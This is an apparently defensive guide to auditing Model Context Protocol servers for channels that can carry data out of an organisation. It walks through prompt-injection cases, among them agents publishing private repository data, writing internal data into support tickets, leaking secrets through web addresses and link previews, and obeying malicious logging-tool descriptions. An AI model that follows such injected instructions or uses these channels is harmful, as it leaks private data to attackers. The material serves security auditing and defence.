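# Auditing Model Context Protocol servers for features that can carry data out of an organisation

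## What is an MCP server, and how can an agent be made to leak data through one?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and the current version dates from 28 July 2026. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an AI application through this protocol. One server might search a company's mail, while another might edit its documents or query its customer database. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling such tools, often many in a row.

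Staff want these connections because they save work, but the connections can also move private data to people who have no right to it, which security teams call exfiltration. Some organisations therefore examine each server before staff may connect it to an agent. Much of this examination concerns what happens when an agent acts on an outsider's behalf using ordinary, well-built features, such as sharing a document or posting a message.

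### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee asks a chat assistant what a certain customer complained about last month. The assistant is the host, meaning the application that runs the model and connects it to one or more MCP servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the host creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with that server. A server can be a program on the employee's laptop or a service on the internet.

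Before the model can use a server, the host fetches a list of the server's tools. Each tool is one function, such as "search tickets", and comes with a name, a plain-language description, a list of parameters and sometimes hints about its behaviour (for instance, that it is read-only). The host puts this tool metadata into the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the employee's question. The model doesn't receive the server's code. It picks a tool based on what the server's author wrote about it, and the protocol cannot guarantee that the description matches the code.

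The model now writes a tool call that names the ticket search and gives the customer's name as its argument. Depending on its settings, the host may ask the employee to approve the call before the client sends it to the server. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the July 2026 version has no opening handshake and no session, so each request includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. The server queries the ticket system and returns the matching tickets as text. The host adds that text to the context, and the model either answers the employee or makes another call.

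The ticket system uses the credentials sent with the query to determine whether to return the tickets. These are usually the employee's own. A server on the laptop typically runs under the employee's account and uses an access token from its settings, while a remote server typically holds a permission that the employee granted when signing in. Some organisations instead give the server a shared service account, which may reach more data than any single employee can. In the usual arrangement, the agent has no identity of its own in the ticket system, so it can read, share or delete whatever the employee's token allows. The ticket system cannot tell whether the employee wanted a particular call.

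According to Model Context Protocol, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces those boundaries. But the results from every server go into the same model context, and the model can copy anything in that context into the arguments of its next tool call.

### Why text in a ticket can redirect the agent

Anyone with the support address can open a ticket. If an outsider's ticket contains instructions for the agent, the agent may read them during a routine search and carry them out. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in content the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term as an allusion to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as part of a database command (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

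Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no separate channel for instructions. As Willison describes it, everything eventually gets glued together into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. That sequence includes the employee's question, the tool metadata and the outsider's ticket. Developers can label the parts and train the model to distrust instructions that arrive in tool results, which makes the model less likely to obey them but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Filtering out everything that looks like an instruction would not work well either, because agents often need to follow instructions found in content, such as when an employee asks one to work through the checklist in a ticket.

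### How often it works

Resistance to prompt injection has improved a great deal. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports attack success rates of roughly 0.1% on single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures. The Opus 4.7 figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic had retired by July 2026 because its models were scoring at or near the maximum.

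The replacement, also from Gray Swan, collects attacks that people devised in public competitions and that worked against several models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results on 1,804 such attacks for Claude Fable 5.1, one version behind the Fable model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. No attack succeeded in the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble an agent working through MCP servers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the other developers' models, and 24% to 53% of the time against most of the rest. An organisation whose staff connect several models to the same servers therefore has to plan for the most vulnerable model in use.

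These percentages depend heavily on the attacker. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's July report and 4.8% in the September one, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks and the test set-up had changed somewhat. A harsher test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves by practising on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. The strongest version of Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 38 of the 40 scenarios, and in 36 when extra filters inspected tool results before the model acted on them.

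Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes pass a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack without the filters came through that model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and the attack succeeded in none of them. That is a good result for the newer model, but a company that buys the product also gets the fallback. Anthropic considers the test much easier for the attacker than real life, since real attackers rarely know the target's set-up and risk discovery with each attempt. That seems fair, and it makes the Shade figures more a stress test than a forecast of how often real attacks would succeed.

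Even the low figures are a concern at scale. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who sent the same message to a thousand agents would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts are not independent, because many of those agents run the same model, and an average of 0.1% may include a few texts that work nearly every time.

The attacker's text can also reach the agent through the user. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request to run a ready-made prompt. One step in the prompt was to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic notes that its model-level defences depend on the user's intent, and here the user had typed the instruction. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection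 may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. An auditor does best to assume that an agent will eventually follow hostile instructions, and to work out what it could then do.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent is open to data theft by prompt injection when it has three things, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything an attacker might have written), and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data off. Removing any one of them stops this particular attack, because the agent then has no private data to steal, the attacker cannot reach the agent, or the agent cannot send the data out.

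The third part is exfiltration capability, the ability to get data to someone outside the organisation. Each tool function or side effect that provides it is an outbound channel. Email is the obvious example, but Willison considers the possibilities almost limitless. He counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or even show the user a link to click. The whole trifecta can come from a single server, as it did with GitHub's official one in 2025, or from several servers combined.

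Auditors concentrate on the third part, outbound channels, largely because the other two are so hard to give up. Access to private data is usually the reason for connecting the server, and untrusted content is nearly everywhere in office work, since any stranger can send an email or fill in a form. An auditor can at least try to list the outbound channels, tool by tool. Willison gathered more than a dozen cases of this kind of theft from commercial AI products between 2023 and 2025, and found that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left. Vendors cannot do this for customers who combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages them to do.

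### Malicious servers and honest ones

Data can leave through an MCP server in two ways. First, a malicious server can steal it. The server's code may send its author a copy of every document it handles, or its tool descriptions may contain hidden instructions that prompt the model to send more data than the task needs. Second, an injected agent, meaning one that is acting on planted instructions, can misuse a legitimate server that works as documented. For example, the agent calls the sharing function with a confidential file and the attacker's address, and the server shares the file.

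A malware check looks for known hostile code, disguised code, and connections to destinations that the server has no reason to contact. An honest server correctly passes, because its sharing function is meant to share data. The hostile part of the attack is text in somebody's inbox or ticket queue, which may not exist yet on the day of the check. Anthropic writes that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data", and gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes its malware checks and then loads a poisoned project description into the model's context. The usual precautions with third-party software, such as fixing the version, verifying signatures and reading the source, address hostile code but miss prompt injection. Logs don't help much afterwards either, because they show the theft as a successful, authorised call.

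Non-malicious servers can also have ordinary bugs. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from a maker of security-testing software, treats an MCP server like any other web API, which accepts requests from any program that can send them. One example of a bug is a tool that some users cannot see in the list but can still call if they know its name. Conventional security testing is good at finding such bugs, and a company should want them fixed, but fixing them all would not remove the sharing function.

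### Where servers come from, and what the audit asks

Staff find MCP servers in three kinds of catalogue. A public registry is an openly accessible list whose operator might not review the servers on it. A vendor connector directory is an AI company's list of servers for its own product. Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its directory, and advises users to treat any others as untrusted and try them first on fake data. An internal marketplace is an organisation's own catalogue of the servers its staff are allowed to connect to agents.

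Only the organisation that runs an internal marketplace knows which data its agents can reach and who counts as an outsider. A vendor reviewing a document server for thousands of customers can establish that the sharing function works safely as software, but each company must decide whether its own agents should have it.

When a tool invites someone to a document by email address, an ordinary code reviewer checks whether the server verifies the caller's right to the document, handles malformed addresses, keeps access tokens out of its logs and avoids libraries with known holes. Someone auditing for exfiltration capability assumes the server does all of this, and that the caller is an agent following injected instructions and making a valid call. The auditor then asks whether the address can belong to anyone, whether the model chooses it or an administrator has restricted the choice, whether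 a person sees the invitation before it goes out, and which documents the credentials can open. A tool with flawless code can fail on every one of these points, and the answers vary between companies. The tool may be harmless if a company's document system already refuses invitations to outside addresses, but at a company that shares files with clients every day, the same tool is an open channel for sending data out.

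## Which sharing, messaging and publishing tools can carry data out?

Some tools are designed to let data out. Sending tools, such as email and chat, deliver content to a recipient. Sharing tools change who can see existing data, for instance by inviting someone to read a document. Publishing tools put content where outsiders can read it, such as in a public bug report or a reply on a customer's ticket. An auditor who knows these three types can find many outbound channels by reading a server's tool list, but the list rarely shows how dangerous each channel is.

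### The recipient test

An auditor can apply a "recipient test" to every tool by asking whether a valid call could let someone outside the organisation read something they could not read before. If a prompt-injected agent could make such a call, the tool is an outbound channel. In practice, the auditor applies the test by answering four questions.

A tool can carry data out if it lets the model choose the recipient, for example through a free-text field for an email address. Even if the model can't choose the recipient, the tool can still send data to an attacker. A ticket-reply tool may take only a ticket number and some text, but the reply goes to whoever opened the ticket, and that could be the attacker. An email tool that can only reply to existing threads has the same weakness, because anyone can start a thread by sending an email.

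A tool's parameter list often doesn't show whether the recipient can be outside the organisation. A group address on the company's own domain may have outside members, and a chat channel may include a client. An auditor can find this out from the settings of the mail, document or chat service.

The amount of content that fits in one call affects the size of a loss more than whether a loss can happen. A password or access key may be only a few dozen characters long and fits in nearly any text field. A customer list may need an attachment or many calls in a row, and then the service's rate limits matter too. Slack allows 100 or more file uploads a minute through its official server, a limit that would do little to slow a thief.

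The main question is whether anyone is likely to notice the action before an outsider has read the data. The employee may get a confirmation prompt before the call runs, or find the message in a sent folder afterwards. Colleagues may notice a strange post in a channel, and the security team may have logs.

### Sending

Email is the simplest case because the tool call contains the address, the subject and the body. Two servers for the same mail service can still differ in whether they send mail. As of June 2026, Google's *MCP Reference* for its own Gmail server listed ten tools, none of which sent mail. The closest was a tool for creating drafts, which accepts recipients, a subject and a body but not attachments, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail. Workato, which sells integration software, offers a different server for the same mailboxes. Its *Gmail MCP server* page lists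 a tool that sends an existing draft, and it allows up to 10 MB of attachments. A company that approved "the Gmail server" without naming the provider would not know whether it had approved sending.

A tool that only writes drafts is safer, because a person has to press send. But a prompt-injected agent could still put private text near the bottom of a long reply the employee asked for, and an employee in a hurry might send it without scrolling. The June list may also be out of date, because by late November 2026 Google's *Configure the Drive MCP server* included "sending emails" among the actions that Google's Workspace servers ask the user to approve.

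Chat tools usually send messages to a conversation. Slack's server can post to any type of conversation, schedule a message for later and upload a file to a channel. In May 2026, Slack added a tool that creates channels, group messages and direct messages on the user's behalf (Slack, 2026). Slack customers can invite guests and share channels with other companies, so a post can reach outsiders who aren't mentioned in the call. Another of the new tools returns the user IDs of a channel's members, but someone still has to work out which IDs belong to outsiders.

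A chat message's visibility depends on where it is sent. Forty colleagues may see a post in a busy internal channel, but a direct message to an outside guest is visible only to the guest and the employee whose account sent it. A scheduled message is sent later, perhaps after the employee has closed the assistant and gone home.

A webhook is a web address to which a service automatically posts data when something happens, such as the arrival of a new order. If the model can fill in that address, whoever controls the address receives the data. Lists of approved domains offer only limited protection, for reasons covered under the less obvious channels. A tool that *creates* a webhook is worse than one that posts to it once, because a single call can send out data for months. Mail-forwarding rules work the same way. Conare's *Hardened Google Workspace MCP* describes a modified server whose developer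 removed the ability to create such rules, send email, share files and add calendar guests, because an agent hijacked by prompt injection could use any of them to send data out.

### Sharing

Sharing features are easy to miss because the shared data doesn't pass through the tool call. Glama, a catalogue of MCP servers, reproduces the code of one tool for sharing Google Drive files. The tool takes a file ID, an email address, a role, a message and a setting for whether to send a notification email, but not the file's contents.

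Suppose an injected agent calls this tool with the ID of a salary spreadsheet and the attacker's address. The server passes the request to the document service, which adds the address to the file's access list and reports success. When the attacker opens the spreadsheet, the file travels directly from the document service to the attacker's browser, without going through the model, the host, the MCP server or the company's network.

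Several common safeguards therefore miss this kind of sharing. A filter that searches tool calls for confidential text won't detect it, because the call contains only an ID and an email address. An egress control, a network rule limiting the outside destinations a program can contact, won't block it either, because the server is contacting the document service as usual. The agent doesn't have to open the spreadsheet, since a search result with the title and ID is enough. Only the document service handles both the permission change and the later download, so auditors should look there for logs and limits. Google includes data loss prevention and audit logging among the controls that Workspace administrators can apply to agents.

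An auditor can't judge the size of a leak from the size of the call. Workato's *Google Drive MCP server* can share folders as well as files with specific people or groups. A 100-character call could share a folder holding ten years of contracts, and in most document services the new reader would also see whatever colleagues add to it later.

Some sharing calls name no recipient, so a check for outside addresses would miss them. A second Drive tool catalogued by Glama lets the caller share a file with a user, a group, a whole domain or anyone. "Anyone" typically makes the file readable by whoever has the link. Unless the attacker already has the link from an old email, the agent has to send it through some other channel.

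Transferring ownership of a file gives away more control than inviting a reader, because the new owner decides who else may open it and the previous owner may be unable to reverse the change. Adding someone to a project or group can also expose much more than it appears to, because the newcomer can open everything the existing members can. An auditor should treat any tool that edits a membership list as a sharing feature, even if its description doesn't contain the word "share".

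Risk ratings can understate the danger of sharing tools. PolicyLayer's *google_drive_share_file*, an entry in a vendor's catalogue of tool risks, rates file sharing as medium risk because the change is reversible. Reversibility is less useful for judging exfiltration than for comparing sharing with permanent deletion, since revoking a reader's access doesn't remove a copy they have already downloaded. Undoing the share helps only if someone notices it in the few minutes or hours before the outsider opens the file.

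Calendar tools can send text and share file links. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Calendar, the caller of the event-creation tool sets the guests' email addresses, the description and any attached file links. A new event with an outside guest is in effect a message, and its description can hold any text the agent writes. A file link doesn't by itself give the guest permission to open the file. The caller also decides whether notification emails go to all guests, only external guests or nobody. The default is all guests, but an agent compromised by prompt injection could turn the emails off so that colleagues on the invitation aren't notified.

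Adding a guest to an existing event is closer to sharing a document. Workato's *Google Calendar MCP server* has a tool that does this, and it needs only the event and the guest's email address. An outsider added this way may then see the agenda, the video link and the names of the other guests. The guest list alone could be valuable if the meeting is about an acquisition.

### Publishing

A publishing tool takes a place as its argument, such as a repository (a project's store of code and files) or a ticket, and anyone who can read that place can read what the tool posts. For example, GitHub says its official server can create and update issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to a repository's files). The same call makes the content visible only to people with access if the repository is private, but to everyone if it is public.

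For this class of tools, the auditor has to check who can see the destination, which can change without any change to the server. The destination may also belong to the company itself. A rule against sending data to outside accounts would not stop an agent from posting to the company's own public repository, where an attacker can collect the data without being named as a recipient in any tool call.

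Published data is visible to everyone, including the victim, but the victim may not notice it before others copy it. On a project with hundreds of open pull requests, a new one containing the data may sit for days before a maintainer reads it. Deleting it then doesn't remove copies that people or automated collectors have already made.

### Classifying the tools of widely used servers

The table applies these classes to the clearly outbound tools in the tool lists published by Google, Workato, Slack and GitHub. The third column describes the case where the company hasn't restricted recipients.

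| Server and tool | Class | Who can receive the data | What one call can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gmail: create a draft | Sending, if a person then sends it | Any email address | Subject and body text |
| Workato Gmail: send a draft | Sending | Any address in the draft | A message with up to 10 MB of attachments |
| Google Calendar: create an event | Sending | Any email address | Title, description and file links |
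| Workato Calendar: add guests | Sharing | Any email address | The details of an existing event |
| Workato Drive: share | Sharing | Chosen people or groups | A file or a whole folder |
| Slack: send a message | Sending | Everyone in the conversation, including guests | Message text |
| Slack: complete a file upload | Sending | Everyone in the chosen channel | A file |
| GitHub: create an issue or pull request | Publishing | Everyone, if the repository is public | Text, or whole files in a pull request |

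Google's own Drive server is missing because its tool list doesn't make clear whether it can share files. The November guide names 15 tools, including ones to create, copy and update files, read a file's permissions and request access, but none is plainly for sharing. Yet the guide includes file sharing among the actions that need approval on Google's Workspace servers, and Google's May announcement, *New* (2026), said the Drive server had "permissions management". An auditor would have to read the parameters of the create, copy and update tools. For example, if the caller can choose the destination folder, saving a file into a folder that outsiders can already open would share it without any sharing tool.

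The permissions that employees grant to the AI application matter as much as the tool list. For Drive, Google's setup guide has the application request permission to read all the user's files, but to change only those the user has created or opened with the application. An agent hijacked by prompt injection would then be unable to reshare most existing files directly, but it could still read a confidential file and save the text as a new one, which it could change freely. For Calendar, the guide lists only read-only permissions, so the tool for creating events should fail until someone grants more, although an auditor who read only the tool list would mark it as an open channel.

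The list of tools a server shows can depend on the access token used to request it. GitHub (2026) says its server hides tools that an older type of token doesn't allow, but shows every tool to a newer type, and the GitHub service then refuses calls that the token doesn't permit. An auditor with a restricted token of the older type could therefore see fewer outbound tools than a developer whose token has more permissions. The auditor should collect the list using the same type of token, with the same permissions, as staff will use.

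Catalogue pages can be incomplete as well. The Slack server's listing in Anthropic's directory, *Slack*, names 11 tools, including ones for sending messages and creating canvases (Slack's shared documents). It omits file uploads, scheduled messages and creating new conversations, all of which appear in Slack's own documentation as of October 2026. The listing warns that Anthropic doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that those tools won't change.

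Whether anyone sees the action before it runs depends partly on which address the host connects to. Google's *MCP Reference* for Drive describes two addresses for the same server. One offers all the tools and prompts the user to approve sensitive calls. The other is for hosts that can't display these prompts, and offers only the tools that can run without approval under the default policy. Google also advises users of the first address to set their host's own prompts to "Always allow" so they aren't asked twice. That is reasonable for this server, but an auditor should check that the employee hasn't switched off prompts for other servers too.

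### The GitHub demonstration, May 2025

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how an agent could publish private data through GitHub's official MCP server. For the demonstration, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the company set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected the server to Claude Desktop.

The attack began with an issue on the public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue, and this one contained instructions for an agent. The user then made a routine request for Claude to look at the repository's open issues. Claude read the planted instructions and followed them, copying data from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

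Each call used a permission that the user had granted. Invariant called the problem a critical vulnerability, but also said that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub alone couldn't fix it by changing the server. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then very recent. Newer models resist such instructions much better, but the route doesn't depend on the model. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant sells tools for detecting this kind of flow, so it had an interest in calling the problem critical, but the published record of the agent's calls supports its account.

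The pull request went to the user's own repository, and the agent didn't choose an outside recipient. An auditor who looked only for email addresses and outside accounts would therefore have passed the tool. To catch it, the auditor would also need to check whether outsiders can read the destination.

GitHub later added several defences, in announcements that don't mention Invariant's demonstration. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking any that contain secrets, meaning access tokens, keys and other credentials. This protection is on by default, but GitHub wrote that it "won't stop non-secret data leaks". The filter would have let through the salary and the plan to move abroad that Invariant's agent published, because neither is a credential. In the same announcement, GitHub added tools for gists, which are snippets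 that users can publish without touching a repository, and this gave the server another way to publish data.

In December 2025, GitHub's server began removing text that a human reader wouldn't see, such as invisible characters and hidden web-page code, from issues and pull requests before passing them to the model (GitHub, 2025). This filter is on by default, but it doesn't remove instructions written in plain view. In public repositories, an optional lockdown mode shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the repository's files, so issues from anyone else don't reach the model.

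Lockdown mode would probably have stopped Invariant's attack, but it also prevents an agent from helping with bug reports from strangers, which many public projects want. It doesn't restrict the publishing tools, so hostile text that arrives by another route, such as an email read through a different server, could still lead to a public pull request. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in lockdown mode on servers that several users share. The software stored one user's view of a repository and applied it to others, so it could treat an outsider's content as a trusted contributor's and pass it to the model.

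### The Atlassian demonstration, June 2025

A month later, researchers at the network security company Cato Networks got data out through a support ticket in Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk software. Customers reach the software through a web portal, and support staff use it internally. Atlassian had released its own MCP server that May.

*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes an attack that begins when an outsider submits a ticket containing instructions for an AI model. A support engineer handles the ticket with an assistant connected to Atlassian's server, perhaps by asking for a summary. The assistant acts with the engineer's permissions, so when it follows the planted instructions it can read internal data that the outsider should never see. It then writes that data into the ticket, and the outsider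 reads it in the portal.

The attacker never connected to the MCP server or needed an employee's password. The agent didn't have to find the attacker's address either, because a help desk replies to the person who wrote in. Commenting on the report, Willison called it another case of the lethal trifecta, with all three parts coming from one product. Cato showed that the attack is possible, but its evidence is thinner than Invariant's. It published a diagram and a video but no success rate, and it didn't explain which approval settings the engineer was using.

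Cato advised companies to block, or raise an alert on, remote MCP calls that create, add or edit anything, and noted that its own product can do so. Blocking these calls would stop data from leaving this way, but it would also stop the assistant from answering tickets, which may be why the company connected it. Alerts would let the assistant keep answering, but on a busy help desk nearly all of them would be about legitimate replies.

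Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, published the day the research was released, included no statement from Atlassian. In an undated note to customers that doesn't mention Cato, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action" and warns of prompt injection. It recommends giving agents as little access as possible, having a person approve any action that changes data, vetting the source of every tool and logging what agents do. This advice is sound, but customers must still work out which tools can pass data to an outsider.

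Much of the work of auditing a help-desk server is checking whether its tools can write messages that customers see. Jira Service Management lets staff write either replies to the customer or internal notes that the customer can't see. A tool restricted to internal notes would have kept Cato's data inside the company. If one tool can write both, the auditor needs to know which it writes by default and whether the model can change the setting.

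The same kind of leak can expose private data held in other products. UpGuard (2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which a coding assistant read support tickets while connected to a company's database through an MCP server from Supabase, a database provider. The assistant's credentials bypassed the database's limits on which rows a user may see. Instructions in a ticket led it to copy access tokens, some belonging to other customers, into the ticket's thread, where the person who opened the ticket could read them.

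## How can data leave through tools that do not look outbound?

A read-only tool can send data out. To fetch a web page, a program must send the page's address to whoever runs the site, and a prompt-injected agent can put private data in that address. An auditor who searches a tool list for words such as "send", "share" or "post" will miss this channel and others that depend on what happens after the tool is called.

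### Web addresses and search queries

A web address often includes data after the site's name, such as a search term or an order number. The site receives all of it and usually keeps it in a log. An attacker who runs a site can plant instructions that lead an agent to request a page there with private data, such as a customer's email, added to the end of the web address. The page can be blank, because the attacker only needs the log. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, the user may never notice, since the agent may make the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link.

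A fetch tool is an outbound channel under the recipient test whenever the model can write the address. Hosts differ in whether a person must approve the request. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, found one agent whose built-in fetch tool ran without the user's approval. The agent's context included workspace details and the contents of open files by default, so an attacker could extract those with the fetch tool alone. An attacker who also exploited a separate weakness that allowed file reading could extract files the user had never opened.

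In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages that had instructions planted in places such as the title or description, and recorded its network traffic. Over 480 runs, the agent sent private data to the researchers' server about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks because the user still got a harmless-looking summary.

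The 89% is a poor guide to current commercial models because the agent ran on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and the researchers had put the private data directly into its context. The answer checks would probably fail with other agents too, since any agent can write a good summary and make a leaking request in the same task. The researchers also had the agent split the data across several requests, which cut their measure of leakage in a single request by 73% and got past simple filters that search outgoing traffic for confidential data.

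OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites an incomplete defence, because many legitimate sites have links that forward the visitor elsewhere. A request can therefore start at a trusted domain and end at the attacker's. OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public pages, which its crawler builds without access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, and the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning before the page loads. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has a similar limit. Its web fetch tool can open only search results and addresses that the user has shared, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

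An agent can leak small amounts of data even if it visits only web addresses that are already public. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a site with one indexed page for each letter and digit. The order in which an agent visits those pages can spell out a secret. This would be very slow for a contract but much faster for an access key, which is short. Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from requesting the same page twice in a session, but he still calls OpenAI's check a significant improvement.

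Search queries also carry data out, but usually to a less dangerous recipient, because an attacker doesn't receive the query unless they run the search service or the MCP server in front of it. Even so, a query that names an acquisition target may have gone to a search company with no duty to keep it secret. An auditor also can't assume that a network rule covers searches. In Claude Desktop, according to Anthropic's *Web tools*, the model provider's own search runs on the provider's infrastructure, and queries travel over the same path as the model's other traffic.

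### Link previews and remote images

A link can leak data even if the agent never opens it. When someone posts a link in a chat app, the app often fetches the page to show a title and a picture. That request contains the whole address, including any data a prompt-injected agent has added to it. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* says that Slack's servers must fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content is there. By default, Slack does this for messages from apps as well as from people.

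When a chat app previews a link that carries data, the data leaves as soon as the message appears, without anyone having to click. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can talk to through chat apps. Its default settings for Telegram left users exposed, and turning off previews stopped the data leaving this way. The exposure comes from the combination of agent and chat app, so an auditor who reviews only the agent could miss it.

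Images can carry data out in the same way. To display an image from the web, the host has to request it, possibly from an address the model has just written. Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft generally blocked such images in Bing Chat that May, while OpenAI added its first check in December but initially left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps. An auditor can't tell from an MCP server's code whether data can leave this way, because the host decides what to display.

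### The Slack server advisory, 2025

Anthropic published several example servers when it introduced MCP, including one for Slack that is separate from Slack's own official server. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* warned that agents posting to chat apps could leak data through link previews. In 2025, Rehberger found that Anthropic's Slack server left these previews on, and described the consequences in Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*.

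A company could configure this server to post only to one private channel. Staff might then reasonably let the agent post without asking, since the worst outcome would seem to be that colleagues see an odd message. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude Desktop to analyse a document and post a summary for the team. Following instructions planted in the document, Claude read the latest message in another Slack channel, added its text to a web address and posted the link to the private channel. Slack fetched the link to make a preview, which sent the message text to Rehberger's web server.

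In a second demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look at a source file that contained instructions in invisible characters. The agent took an access key from a settings file on the developer's computer and posted it to Slack inside a link. If the link led to an image, Slack requested it several times, leaking the data each time.

Posting to an internal channel was enough to leak the data, even though the channel had no outside members and nobody clicked the link. The request to the attacker's site came from Slack's servers, so only ordinary traffic to Slack would have passed through a firewall on the company's own network. An auditor who checked the channel's membership would have wrongly cleared the tool.

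Rehberger proposed adding two lines to the functions that post messages and replies, one to turn off previews for ordinary links and the other for images and other media. According to Slack's documentation, developers need both, and should consider disabling previews for messages from a language model. Doing so has little downside, because colleagues can still click the link.

Anthropic never applied the fix. Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later, though Rehberger couldn't tell whether the two were related. Anthropic doesn't plan to fix security flaws in its archived servers. At the time, people were downloading the package more than 14,000 times a week. The ecosyste.ms package record, *@modelcontextprotocol/server-slack*, marks the package as deprecated and dates its last version to 25 April 2025, a month before Rehberger's report.

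Rehberger did not expect the flaw to get a CVE, the public identifier that lets security scanners recognise a known flaw, but one appeared on 2 July. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck. Rehberger scored it 7.5.

A scanner that matches package names would still miss copies of the code. Zencoder's *slack-mcp-server*, for example, includes code from Anthropic's original along with substantial changes. The auditor has to check the preview settings in each such server. Slack's official server needs the same check because Slack describes its message tool without mentioning previews.

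### Logs, error reports and analytics

Developers often add a monitoring service to their software to learn about crashes. In an MCP server, that service may also receive the data that passes through the tools. According to Sentry's documentation page *MCP (Model Context Protocol) for Python*, the widely used error-reporting service collects tool arguments and results by default. A document-search server using these defaults could send the text of its results to the developer's Sentry account, and the tool list would not show this. Versions of Sentry's library before 3.0 left out tool results by default, so a routine update could increase the data that leaves the company.

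Automatic filters remove only part of the sensitive data. PostHog's *Privacy and redaction* describes an analytics add-on for MCP servers that sends each tool call's arguments and result to PostHog. The add-on removes passwords, access keys and other text that looks like a credential. It also removes email addresses and phone numbers from the agent's stated reason for the call, but leaves them in the arguments and results, because ordinary data there often has the same format. A customer's phone number returned by a database search would therefore reach PostHog. Developers can delete the arguments and results before anything is sent, so the auditor should look for that setting.

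A server's privacy documentation may be wrong about what data the server sends out. In early 2026 the maintainers of XcodeBuildMCP, a server for building Apple apps, compared their code with their privacy documentation. Their *Investigation* found that the server sent every logged error to Sentry, including failures in the user's own projects, with the user's name and folder locations attached. The documentation understated how much the server collected. The maintainers turned off the recording of tool inputs and outputs and began removing sensitive text from reports. It isn't clear how much tool data had already left, since Sentry held no records of individual tool calls when the maintainers checked.

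In these cases the data goes to the developer or the developer's supplier, and the company may accept this if a contract covers it. A malicious developer can exploit the same expectation that software keeps logs. The postmark-mcp code sent out a hidden copy of each email itself, whereas a logging tool can get the model to send the data.

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious server with a logging tool, using four models and five legitimate servers. One of the malicious server's tool descriptions told the model to call the logger at the end of each task. The call was meant to include the user's question, another server's response and the agent's answer. In the 18 model-server combinations where the tools worked properly, the model made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs. In 16 of the 18, the share of user tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points,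 so a completed task was no evidence that the data had stayed private.

The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind those of late 2026. The attack also fails if the host asks the user to approve the logging call separately and the user refuses. Still, a reviewer shouldn't approve a tool just because it is labelled as a compliance or debugging tool, since the label doesn't show who can read the log.

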